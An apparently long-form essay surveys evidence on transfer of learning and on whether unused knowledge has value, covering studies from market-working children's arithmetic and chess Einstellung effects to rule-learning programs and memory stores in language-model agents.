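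Studies of ordinary schooling provide stronger evidence that general ability can change. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies that compared people with more and less education, including studies of laws that raised the school-leaving age. They found that each additional year of education raised IQ scores by roughly one to five points. The gain may reflect particular skills that schools teach and the tests reward, rather than an improvement in a single underlying ability. But schools teach many subjects over many years, unlike a chess club that meets for a few months.

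These programmes train mental capacities and teach very little knowledge. A typical working-memory exercise asks whether the item now on the screen is the same as the one two or three items back. Weeks of this practice teach nothing that a person could retrieve or adapt to solve a problem about fractions. The programmes' failures are evidence against the idea, which Whitehead called dangerous, of sharpening the mind first and using it later. They are much weaker evidence on whether people can use knowledge from one field in another.

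### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Arithmetic is a better test because the same sums come up in very different settings. A 1980s study of five Brazilian child street vendors found that they could calculate prices fluently without doing well at school mathematics. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on a far larger scale in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (*Nature*, 2025). They studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school, and 471 Delhi schoolchildren who had never sold anything in a market.

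Researchers posing as customers bought awkward quantities of two goods from each working child. In one example, the customer asks for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pays with a 200-rupee note. The child has to work out that the potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, which makes a total of 37 rupees and change of 163. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the children got each sale right by their second attempt, mostly by doing the arithmetic in their heads. The same children then took a standard Indian school test. Only 32% could solve division problems such as 918 ÷ 7, and 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another.

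The Delhi studies put working children and schoolchildren side by side.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real for the working children and pretend for the schoolchildren | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Bare subtraction and division problems, asked aloud | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a market, first attempt | 36% | 1% |
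| The same problem, second attempt with a hint | 50% | 5% |

The schoolchildren made pretend sales with plastic vegetables and plastic money, had no time limit, and could write things down. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated the exercise with a time limit and no paper, only 10% of schoolchildren gave the right change.

The word problem was meant to be equally familiar to both groups. In it, peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. A boy called Vishal, who has brought 200 rupees to market, buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. Children had to work out how much money he had left, which is 200 − 45 − 18 = 137 rupees. Schoolchildren solve word problems regularly, but almost none of them could solve this one without paper. On paper they were accurate but extremely slow. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing 24 eight times and adding, and 17% relied heavily on tally marks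 or similar counting.

Working children often used shortcuts, such as turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. School methods of multiplication depend on the same property of numbers, but the children who had discovered it at work had not mastered those methods. Children who had learned the methods did not seem to use the property. Working children who were still at school did no better on Vishal's problem than those who had left, though they did almost twice as well on abstract problems.

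Banerjee and colleagues checked several other explanations. Paying working children for correct answers made no difference, and neither did offering schoolchildren tokens to exchange for gifts. Encouragement and an easier start made working children less stressed but no more accurate. The working children also hadn't just memorised their prices, because 88% could still calculate a sale when the price of their own goods changed. The figure fell to 69% when the sale also included a second item.

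Some arithmetic may still transfer, despite the paper's title. Working out a sale requires multiplication, addition and subtraction but no long division, so the very low division scores partly reflect a skill the children didn't learn at the market. A fairer comparison used addition and multiplication problems with the same numbers, asked aloud with or without a concrete setting. Working children got 72% right with the setting and 64% without it, while schoolchildren got 73% and 78%. The setting helped the working children and hindered the schoolchildren, as the theory of shared elements would predict, but the differences are modest.

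The children's trouble with subtraction is harder to explain away, since they gave correct change all day. Banerjee and colleagues think that abstract problems lead working children to use school procedures they have learned badly. The children's use of paper fits this explanation. In Delhi, 4% used paper for a hypothetical sale of their own goods, 41% for two goods sold in unfamiliar units, and 58% for sums with no setting.

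A reminder of the market did not help these children, although a hint had helped people use the fortress story. Suggesting a concrete setting for an abstract problem changed working children's scores by −2 percentage points, and suggesting that they round the numbers changed them by 1 point. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. For schoolchildren, a hint about Vishal's problem was no better than a second try. So these children had more to overcome than a failure to notice that what they knew applied. They may have needed practice at translating one kind of problem into the other.

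Nobody assigned children to markets or classrooms at random, and the Delhi schoolchildren in the first comparison were on average a grade ahead, so the two groups differed in more than their experience of selling. Comparing each child's own scores in different settings gives sounder evidence. Some experimental evidence also suggests that teaching can build the missing connection. In an earlier trial in Delhi, number games at preschool improved children's intuitive grasp of number but not their later school mathematics. Banerjee and colleagues report that two more recent trials paired such games with mathematical symbols, and that children made lasting gains in both skills.

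### From reading to mathematics

A reading programme in the United States produced gains in a subject it did not teach. In *Time to Transfer*, Kim, Gilbert and colleagues (2024) tested the Model of Reading Engagement, which uses science and social studies to teach young children to read. Its lessons return to related topics each year so that pupils build vocabulary and schemas along with facts. The trial included 2,870 pupils at thirty schools in a large south-eastern district, and the researchers randomly chose which schools would use the programme from the first grade. During the pandemic, every third-grader in both groups received the materials, so the trial compared three years of the programme with one.

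At the end of third grade, pupils with the full programme were ahead by 0.14 standard deviations in reading about science, 0.11 in general reading comprehension and 0.12 in mathematics. Fourteen months after the programme finished, they were still ahead by 0.12 in reading and 0.16 in mathematics. The comparison schools had ordinary lessons rather than a rival programme, so the study falls short of the standard that Sala and Gobet set. But excitement about something new is unlikely to explain higher scores on a state mathematics test more than a year later.

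Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, examined how a reading programme could have raised fourth-grade mathematics scores. They separated the part of the gain that came through third-grade reading from the rest. The programme raised reading by about 0.13 standard deviations, and pupils one standard deviation better at reading scored 0.56 standard deviations higher in mathematics a year later, after allowing for earlier scores in both subjects. Multiplying the two gives 0.07, about half of the total gain of 0.14.

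The part of the mathematics gain that came through reading came mostly through broad reading ability, as measured by standardised tests. Pupils in the programme also knew more of the background to the passages in a reading test, but neither this knowledge nor greater enjoyment of reading explained their gain in mathematics. This counts against the idea that science facts themselves help with mathematics, but it is weak evidence about knowledge in general. The background test had only nine questions and a reliability of 0.55, against 0.90 for the 36-question vocabulary test, and an unreliable test makes it hard to detect any effect of what it measures. It also covered what pupils needed for particular passages, and there is little reason to expect that to help with arithmetic.

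The figure of one half is less secure than the total gain because the study randomised which schools got the programme, but not which pupils became good readers. Something else, such as general ability, could improve both reading and mathematics. Gilbert and Kim calculate that an unmeasured influence would need to correlate at about 0.34 with both reading and mathematics to make the link between them statistically insignificant. They consider this a high threshold, but executive function, the ability to direct attention and keep track of goals, might meet it.

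Whether any of this counts as far transfer depends on what the mathematics tests contain. The state's published fourth-grade papers consist largely of word problems. In one, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday, and the pupil has to find Thursday's order. The answer is 1,251 − 879 = 372. A child who is good at adding but takes the word "more" as a sign to add will get 2,130. On Thorndike's theory, reading is an element that the reading lesson and this problem share, so we should expect better readers to score higher.

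Gilbert and Kim describe three ways to count the gain. If far transfer means any benefit in an untaught subject, the whole 0.14 counts. If it means applying a particular skill in a new setting, the 0.07 explained by reading counts, and they prefer this measure. Someone who wants evidence of more general thinking would regard reading a word problem as fairly near transfer and count only the part of the gain that reading does not explain. That part is the least understood, since it could include better reasoning, better memory or errors in measuring reading.

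The researchers did not have scores on individual questions, which would help explain the gains. If the programme raised scores only on word problems, pupils were probably reading the questions better. If it also raised them on bare sums, something more general must have changed. The trial still gives good evidence that years of teaching in one subject can help in another, probably because reading, unlike chess and most other skills, is part of so many school tasks.

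### Teaching the methods themselves

None of these programmes set out to teach a method for finding and adapting what one knows. The best-known attempt to teach one is George Pólya's set of heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems. The mathematician and educational researcher Alan Schoenfeld tested them in a small experiment in 1979, which is relevant to Sweller's complaint that controlled experiments had never shown such teaching to work.

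Seven university students spent the same amount of time on the same practice problems and saw the same solutions. Four of them also received a list of five strategies: drawing a diagram, trying small whole numbers to look for a pattern, arguing by contradiction, solving a simpler version with fewer variables, and setting intermediate goals. Schoenfeld pointed out to these four where each solution used one of the strategies. They went from solving about 20% of the test problems to 65%. The other three solved 25% both before and after.

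Seven people are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and the test problems suited the strategies on the list. Still, the three students without the list had seen every strategy used and apparently did not learn them. Sweller and his colleagues could fairly answer that the strategies are mathematical knowledge, and that the experiment never tested them outside mathematics.

Schoenfeld came to think that Pólya's heuristics are too broad to follow as they stand. To "look at special cases", for example, a student has to do something different for each kind of problem. If the problem concerns any whole number *n*, it may help to try 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it concerns the roots of polynomials, it is better to choose polynomials that factorise easily. Someone who already knows many such techniques will recognise them in Pólya's phrase, but a beginner may not know what to do. Ryle's chess pupil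 had much the same difficulty with maxims.

Schoenfeld therefore taught the narrower techniques separately, and also taught students to keep track of their own work. He had filmed students attempting unfamiliar problems and found that in roughly 60% of attempts they quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whether or not it was working. In class he kept asking students what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed this pattern. His questions apply to any branch of mathematics, so they are closer to a general method than most of Pólya's advice, though students still needed to know some mathematics to answer them.

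With the psychologist Douglas Herrmann, Schoenfeld also asked students to sort problems before and after an intensive month of the course. At first they grouped problems that looked alike, but afterwards their groupings were much closer to those of mathematics professors. Students who spent the month on a computer programming course changed their sorting little. Because the students on Schoenfeld's course learned the methods and reorganised their knowledge at the same time, the study could not show whether the methods would have helped students who went on sorting as before.

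The best evidence that a rule learned in one subject can help in others comes from statistics. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. A short lesson improved their reasoning about everyday matters, including some the examples had not covered. The researchers also telephoned students on a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport, and asked why baseball's best new player of the year usually does worse the following season. Students near the end of the course were more likely than those at the beginning to give a statistical answer, such as that the first season was probably lucky, although nobody had told them the survey concerned statistics.

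Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, a rule that applies in almost any field, using examples from either sport or ability testing. People tested immediately did equally well in both subjects. After two weeks, people did worse in the subject they had not practised, but still better than those with no training.

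## Is unused knowledge worthless, useful or harmful?

"Unused" knowledge can mean knowledge that a person has not needed yet or knowledge that they cannot use. The first kind has some value today, roughly the chance of needing it multiplied by how much it would help. Someone who learns the law of large numbers, for example, may go a year without needing it and then need it badly. The strict reading of the claim, that unused knowledge is worth nothing, is more plausible for knowledge that its owner cannot apply to anything, perhaps because it is too vague to state or because the owner seems to have forgotten it.

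### Learning that appears only later

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group first found food on the eleventh day. From the twelfth day these rats made about as few wrong turns as those that had always found food. One meal cannot have taught them the whole maze, so they must have learned much of the layout on the earlier runs without food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

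These rats did not use their knowledge for ten days, but they could use it as soon as they had a reason to. Because they already had the means to use it, the experiment does not show what knowledge is worth without such means. The experiment does give us a good reason not to conclude from behaviour alone that an animal or a pupil has learned nothing.

Layla Unger and Vladimir Sloutsky looked for latent learning in people. In their conference paper *Ready to Learn* (Unger and Sloutsky, 2018), 72 adults played a fast game with pictures of imaginary creatures. A creature appeared in the middle of the screen and jumped left or right, and the player pressed a key to show which way. Nobody told the players there were two kinds of creature, Flurps and Jalets, which differed in their antennae and, less reliably, in five other features. For a third of the players, all the Flurps jumped one way and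 the Jalets the other. For another third, the same creatures jumped either way regardless of kind. The rest saw unrelated creatures.

All three groups sped up at about the same rate, so the first group had apparently not learned to predict the jumps. Everyone then learned to tell Flurps from Jalets, with feedback after each answer. The first group got more answers right than either of the others. Players who had seen the same creatures jump without any pattern did no better than players who had never seen them, so in this study seeing the creatures beforehand helped only when the two kinds differed in what they did next.

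Unger and Sloutsky then ran five experiments with 438 adults, reported in a 2022 paper with the same main title, *Ready to Learn*. Incidental exposure helped people learn the categories quickly once someone taught them, even when they had shown no sign of firmly learning them beforehand. It helped only when many features occurred together, as feathers, wings and beaks do in birds. "They had not learned yet, but they were ready to learn," Unger says in Grabmeier's *Just Being Exposed to New Things Makes People ‘Ready to Learn’*. *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* (Schmid, Haziq and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit in mice, so the effect may not be limited to people.

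The players lacked two names and someone to correct them, and the teaching supplied both. If using knowledge means applying it deliberately, these results refute the strict reading, because the players benefited from knowledge they did not know they had. The results also fit the conditional reading, because the exposure helped only once the teaching began.

Exposure did not help everyone, however. In *Without even Trying*, Unger, Weichart and colleagues (2023) tracked the eye movements of 49 students during a similar experiment and used a computer model to estimate what they had picked up. Before anyone mentioned categories, students who had seen creatures of two kinds were already paying more attention to the features that went together. But some of them seem to have started the lesson with the two names the wrong way round, and these students learned more slowly at first. Those who started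 with the names the right way round had an advantage too small to be statistically significant. The same latent knowledge could therefore help or hinder a student, depending on whether their first guess at the names happened to be right.

### Relearning what seems forgotten

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a value in knowledge that he could no longer recall. In *Memory* (1885), he describes learning lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waiting, and then learning the same lists again. He measured how much time he saved:

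savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

Ebbinghaus measured how much less time he needed to relearn a list than to learn it the first time. He saved 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and about 21% after a month. At 21%, a list that took 1,000 seconds to learn would take 790 seconds to relearn. A test of recall would have missed some of these savings, because a person who cannot recite any of a list may still relearn it faster than a new one.

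The American psychologist Harold Burtt took this idea further with his son. When the boy was between 15 months and three years old, Burtt read him passages of Sophocles in Greek, which he did not understand. At eight, the boy needed an average of 317 repetitions to memorise some of these passages and 435 for similar new ones. By 14 the advantage had shrunk to about 8%, and by 18 it had gone. This was only one child, but it suggests that even knowledge with almost no apparent use can make later learning easier for some years.

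These are the best cases against the strict reading. Ebbinghaus and the boy only had to meet the same material again, without a better method of retrieval, for what remained of it to become useful. The old knowledge had some value even while it lay unused, because without it the second attempt would have taken longer. This is true even if, as a defender of the strict reading can answer, the second attempt brought the knowledge back into use. The value was small, though, and limited to relearning the same thing, which is about the nearest kind of transfer. It gives no reason to expect that forgotten algebra will help with a new kind of problem.

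### Two medical literatures

Knowledge can also go unused because no one person has all of it. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical articles that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers and toes lose their blood supply in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too readily. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help these patients, which neither group of articles had suggested. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped people tolerate cold for longer if they had Raynaud's on its own, but not if it resulted from another disease.

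Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". It went unused for lack of a reader who looked at both literatures and asked what they had in common. He and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program that lists the terms two sets of articles share so that researchers can look for such links deliberately.

This example supports the conditional reading, including the claim that a larger store is worth more to someone who can search it. A library with articles on 1,000 topics has 499,500 pairs of topics that might fit together, and one with 2,000 topics has almost two million. Doubling the topics roughly quadruples the possible connections, but also the number of pairs someone would have to check. Most pairs lead nowhere, so the extra ones are worth little without a good index.

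We cannot tell from this example how much a typical unread article is worth, because historians of science remember the neglected findings that turned out to matter and nobody counts the ones that never did. Each fact about fish oil was also already useful to the people who studied fish oil. The connection had no value until Swanson noticed it, but before then it arguably was not knowledge.

### The water jars

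Abraham Luchins's water jar experiments are the best-known evidence that knowledge can do harm. People who had solved five problems with the same method (fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first once and the third twice) usually kept using it even when a shorter one would also work. This wasted a little effort but still gave the right answer.

Luchins then gave them a problem that the recipe could not solve. For instance, if the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25, the recipe gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42. The answer is simply to fill the first jar and pour off 3. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that 64% of people trained on the recipe failed to solve this kind of problem, compared with 5% of those without the training.

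More practice makes this worse. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems that required the long method. They then gave everyone two problems solvable by either method, one solvable only by the short method, and two more solvable by either.

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
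|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that needed the short method | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

One practice problem was enough to keep most people from using the short method when both methods worked, but it took much more practice to keep them from finding it when they needed it. The students with 40 practice problems also became fast, solving the last one in 18 seconds on average, while those with one practice problem took 32. A short period of practice had made them what Hatano and Inagaki call routine experts.

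Each group had only 13 or 14 students on average, so the individual percentages are rough. Overall, 83% of the students solved the problem that needed the short method, so the effect was much weaker than in Luchins's experiments. A warning can weaken the effect further. When Luchins asked some people to write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, many of them noticed the shorter method.

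### Chess experts and a familiar checkmate

Solving five puzzles, or even 40, hardly makes someone an expert, and real experts might know enough to avoid the trap. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet therefore gave strong chess players a position that White could win in two ways and asked them to find the shortest win. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence known to all good players, in which White sacrifices the queen to block the enemy king's escape. The other was a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position. The table shows how many found the three-move mate, and a dash marks a test that players in that row did not take.

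| Players, with standard deviations above the average | Familiar mate possible | Familiar mate impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (5.5) | 100% | – |
| International masters (5) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A players (2) | – | 63% |
| Class B players (1) | – | 13% |
| Class C players (0) | – | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, masters about as well as Class B players, and candidate masters no better than average players. The familiar idea therefore lowered their performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player almost never loses. The figure of three is approximate because the groups had only six to eleven players each, but the drop from 100% to 0% among candidate masters is exact.

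Players underestimate the effect. Twelve experts who saw both solutions predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

All the players said they had looked for a shorter solution. In a second 2008 paper, *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used eye movements to check where the players had looked. The players kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate, even while they believed they were searching for something else, and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter solution. In a 2014 magazine article with the same title, Bilalić and McLeod quote a player who refused to believe that the quick mate had been there all along: "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

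The familiar idea kept distracting the chess players after it had stopped working, and this slowed them down. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that players who had seen the first position took 78 seconds to solve the second, while similar players who had not seen the first took 37.

These results are easy to exaggerate, because White wins with either checkmate and a player who settles for the smothered mate loses nothing in a real game. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested whether experts would also choose a familiar move that was bad. When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of 17 experts and 8 of 17 novices chose it. When it was a blunder, none of the experts chose it, and most of the novices avoided it. The experts apparently checked whether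 their first idea worked, and tended to stop looking for a better one if it did.

That habit saves time in chess but is more dangerous when a person needs to find every problem. Bilalić and McLeod compare the chess players to radiologists who spot one abnormality on a chest X-ray and miss a second, though they see it immediately when it appears alone.

All the grandmasters found the shorter mate, although they too had thought of the smothered mate first. They spent only about seven seconds looking for something better, no longer than the players who failed. The most knowledgeable players were therefore the least hindered by their knowledge, which suggests that more knowledge can be the remedy. Bilalić and McLeod add that even grandmasters failed when the problems were tricky enough. Whatever helped these players become grandmasters may also have made them more flexible to begin with.

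Knowledge can also interfere outside its own field. In 1998 the psychologist Jennifer Wiley gave people sets of three words and asked for a fourth that went with all of them. For *plate*, *broken* and *shot*, the answer is *glass*, but a baseball fan may get stuck on *home*, which goes only with the first two. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on such items than people who knew little. Bilalić and colleagues object that this doesn't show how flexible experts are within their own field. That is a fair objection, but the study is still a good example of people failing to see that what they know is irrelevant.

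### Remembering what was not there

Knowledge can also distort memory. In *The Dark Side of Expertise* (2007), Castel, McCabe and colleagues showed 40 students the names of 11 animals, such as dolphins, broncos and bears, that are also the names of American football teams. After ten minutes on another task, the students wrote down the names they remembered, and later took a football quiz. The 20 who knew more about football recalled more of the animals, but they also mistakenly recalled more eagles, panthers and cardinals, which are team names that had not been on the list. The two groups did equally well on a list of body parts, so their general memory was probably about equally good.

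The students who knew football could run through the teams in their heads, which would bring back both names they had seen and names they had not. Knowing any category well probably has this drawback. Across all the students, false memories were slightly more common for body parts, which everyone knows well, than for animals.

The harm may also be smaller than the title of Castel and colleagues' paper suggests. Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, tested how well fans of American football and ice hockey remembered team logos. As Castel and colleagues would predict, the fans were more likely to say wrongly that they had seen a logo if it came from their own sport. But they were also more likely to say yes to logos from that sport that they had seen. Once Johnson and colleagues allowed for this greater readiness to say yes, the fans could tell old logos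 from new equally well in both sports. They seemed to recognise a logo without knowing whether they remembered it from the experiment or from years of watching games. They remembered unfamiliar photographs of games better when the photographs showed their own sport.

### When learned rules slow a program down

In all these cases, knowledge did harm because it came to mind. The students applied the recipe, the chess players kept looking at the smothered mate, and the football fans thought of the Eagles. These are examples of bad reuse, so they do not support Whitehead's complaint about ideas that the mind receives and never uses. Unused knowledge would have to do harm in some other way, such as by slowing down the search for something useful. This is hard to test in people, because nobody can remove a fact from someone's head and time them again. Programmers can remove a rule from a computer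 program and time it again, and in the 1980s they found that many correct rules were worse than useless, which they called the utility problem.

PRODIGY, a program described in Steven Minton's 1988 book, solved problems such as stacking blocks and scheduling jobs in a workshop by trying out sequences of actions. It worked out why a choice had turned out well or badly and turned the explanation into a rule for similar choices. A good rule kept it from exploring a dead end. But at each choice the program had to check whether its rules applied, and some rules took a long time to check. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state that a rule is worth having when it saves more time in total than the program spends checking it.

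Suppose a program faces 1,000 choices in solving a problem and takes 2 milliseconds at each one to check whether a rule applies. Checking takes 2 seconds in total. If the rule applies to ten of the choices and saves 100 milliseconds each time, it saves 1 second. The rule is correct and helps whenever it applies, but the program would finish a second sooner without it. If the programmer can simplify the rule so that each check takes half a millisecond, total checking time falls to half a second and the rule becomes worth keeping. This is the same calculation as in the earlier model of a stored item's value, with checking in place of search.

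PRODIGY both simplified its new rules and deleted those that took more time than they saved. It estimated these times as it worked on further problems. Zito-Wolf (1991), in a review of Minton's *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. With these it solved problems two to three times as fast as it had without any, nearly matching its speed with rules written by people. Both simplifying and deleting were critical. The method did not work everywhere, and *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* analyses the kinds of problem in which this sort of learning fails to save time.

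Markovitch and Scott (1988) found in *The Role of Forgetting in Learning* that most of what their program learned had a negative value, although it was correct and came from solving similar problems. Deleting items at random sometimes improved the program's performance substantially. An item's value also depended on what else the program knew, so nobody could judge an item on its own.

Stored sequences of moves, called macros, have a similar drawback. Finkelstein and Markovitch explain in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* that each macro gives the program another option at every step. If a program has three possible moves at each step and needs six steps to solve a problem, there are 3⁶ = 729 sequences to try. Adding three macros doubles the options at each step and raises the total to 6⁶ = 46,656. But if the macros cut the solution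 to three steps, the total is only 6³ = 216. The same macros can slow the program down greatly or speed it up, depending on whether they suit the problem.

Markovitch and Scott's later paper, *Information Filtering* (1993), defines harmful knowledge as knowledge whose removal would improve a system's performance. They attribute the harm to knowledge being incorrect, irrelevant to the problems at hand, or redundant, meaning that the system could work it out from what it already has. They knew of no harmful item that was correct, relevant reasonably often and not redundant. Even incorrect knowledge can be worth keeping, since the benefit of a rule that is right in most cases may outweigh the harm from its mistakes.

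Markovitch and Scott's own program, LASSY, had trouble with redundant knowledge. It stored results it had proved so that it would not have to prove them again. This saved time on proofs that succeeded. But before giving up on a proof that failed, the program had to try every route, and each stored result added another route to a conclusion it could already reach. If ten steps of a proof each have one extra route, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to try instead of one. Markovitch and Scott kept the stored results but stopped LASSY from using them on any step that would probably fail. In effect, they improved how the program selected when to use its knowledge.

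Better indexing can also speed up checking. In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993), the computer scientist Robert Doorenbos changed how two programs compared their rules with the current situation, and they could then learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. Idle knowledge can therefore do harm, as Harman's advice against clutter implies, but how much depends on how the knowledge is searched.

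People cannot delete facts at will, but ordinary forgetting may have some of the same effect. In 1991 John R. Anderson and Lael Schooler counted words in *New York Times* headlines. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and this chance fell with time in much the same way as people's recall does. If people find it harder to recall what they have not needed lately, what they recall easily will tend to be what they are likely to need. Ebbinghaus's savings suggest that much of the rest is not entirely lost, and that a person who needs it again can relearn it in less time than it first took to learn.

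## What AI systems that store their own experience show

The most useful experiment for this dispute would give two people identical memories and different ways of searching them. Nobody can do this, but researchers can come close with language models, AI programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Developers can then add a second store outside the weights, usually of ordinary text, which they can freeze, edit, copy to another model or search in a different way.

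### How an agent keeps and finds its past

An agent is a language model that issues a command, such as clicking a link or running a program, reads the result and then issues another. When the task ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless the developer saves something. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared four things to save from programming tasks: the raw record of commands and results, a workflow made of the useful steps, a summary of what happened and why it worked or failed, and an "insight" (short, general advice that mentions no particular file). Other systems save working code for the agent to run again.

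Most agents find memories using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent compares the new task's embedding with those of the stored items and copies the closest few into the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts work. The model must then judge which items apply and adapt those that do. Because the agent searches before every task, it always has the equivalent of the hint that Gick and Holyoak gave some of their students.

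### One store, searched in different ways

Kim and colleagues had the model GPT-5-mini write insights about several kinds of programming task, then tested it on other kinds. They kept the 431 stored insights the same and changed only how the agent used them.

| How the agent used the store | Tasks solved within three tries |
|---|---|
| No memory | 58.4% |
| The model picked three of the 20 closest insights | 59.8% |
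| The model rewrote the closest insights to fit the task | 60.8% |
| The agent used the three closest insights as they stood | 63.0% |

The same store raised success by 1.4 points with one method and 4.6 with another. Both gains are small, since 4.6 points is only about a dozen of nearly 300 tasks. Oddly, the simplest method did best. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard to predict at the start of a long task which knowledge the agent will need. When they kept the method fixed and enlarged the store, success rose with the number of insights. Both results fit the conditional reading.

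*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) reports a much larger effect. An agent acted on only about one of 12 stored facts about its user (8%). After its text memory was rewritten, the agent acted on 64% of the facts in tasks like the earlier ones and 53% in different tasks. The test used only three histories, and results varied widely between them. The rewrite also changed the store itself, so the result fits the view that the organisation of knowledge is the method of reuse.

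### Libraries of code that nobody reused

Early attempts to build reusable stores went badly. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that wrote computer-checkable proofs using a growing library of lemmas, small proved results that can serve as steps in later proofs. It solved more problems than earlier systems, and the library seemed to be the reason.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined the records of a system that had learned over 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them were in the prompts that led to successful proofs, and only one appeared word for word in two proofs. A second system, TroVE, wrote Python functions for mathematics questions and successfully reused a function three times in 3,201 questions. The reused functions tested whether a number was prime or a perfect square. When the researchers prevented TroVE from reusing functions but gave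 it the same number of attempts, it did better on three of the four kinds of question they tried.

Their follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), looked for lemmas that LEGO-Prover had copied with changes. The system adapted lemmas for individual proofs, but there was no sign that it reused them in others. It also needed about six times as much computation per attempt as the simpler method it had beaten. With GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%. When both had the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8%, which almost eliminated its advantage.

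The library may be only part of the problem. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the mathematics questions given to TroVE shared little that standard Python code didn't already cover, which would have left hardly anything to reuse. The models were also much weaker than today's. But the studies showed how easily a system with a memory can improve for reasons unrelated to its memory, so later claims need to be checked for this.

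### Lessons that helped on new tasks

Azam, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2025), in *Reflection-Based Memory For Web navigation Agents*, had an agent store short reflections on its attempts to use websites, such as that a recipe site has no filter for preparation time. When the agent attempted new but similar tasks, it received the five reflections from the most similar earlier tasks. Its success rate rose by 11 percentage points, or about eight of the 70 tasks, and it needed 8.5 steps per task, down from 11.9. Because it took fewer steps, the gain is less likely to have come from extra computation.

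A harder test is to freeze the lessons and give them to a different model. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 50 tasks and post what they had learned to a forum, where other agents supported or challenged each claim. A model then condensed the claims that survived. After ten rounds, the researchers froze the condensed claims and tested them on 20 unseen tasks of the same general kind, which they chose because both models had failed them in a trial run without lessons. The grid puzzles in the table are of a type Chollet designed, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

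| Model and task | No lessons | Lessons from GPT-5.4-mini | Lessons from Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, programming | 8.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, programming | 3.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, grid puzzles | 23.3% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, grid puzzles | 13.3% | 28.3% | 23.3% |

Lessons helped in every case, including when another company's model had written them, but the smallest gain was less than one task. Before each attempt, a model turned the lessons into a short memo about the task. A memo written without the lessons would have been a better baseline, because thinking about a task beforehand may itself help.

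Notes can help even more when the task stays the same, which is the nearest kind of transfer. In *Forage V2*, Xie (2026) gave one of Anthropic's weaker models the notes that a stronger one had made while listing NVIDIA's desktop graphics cards. The weaker model's coverage rose from 93.1% to 98.6%, at little more than half the cost.

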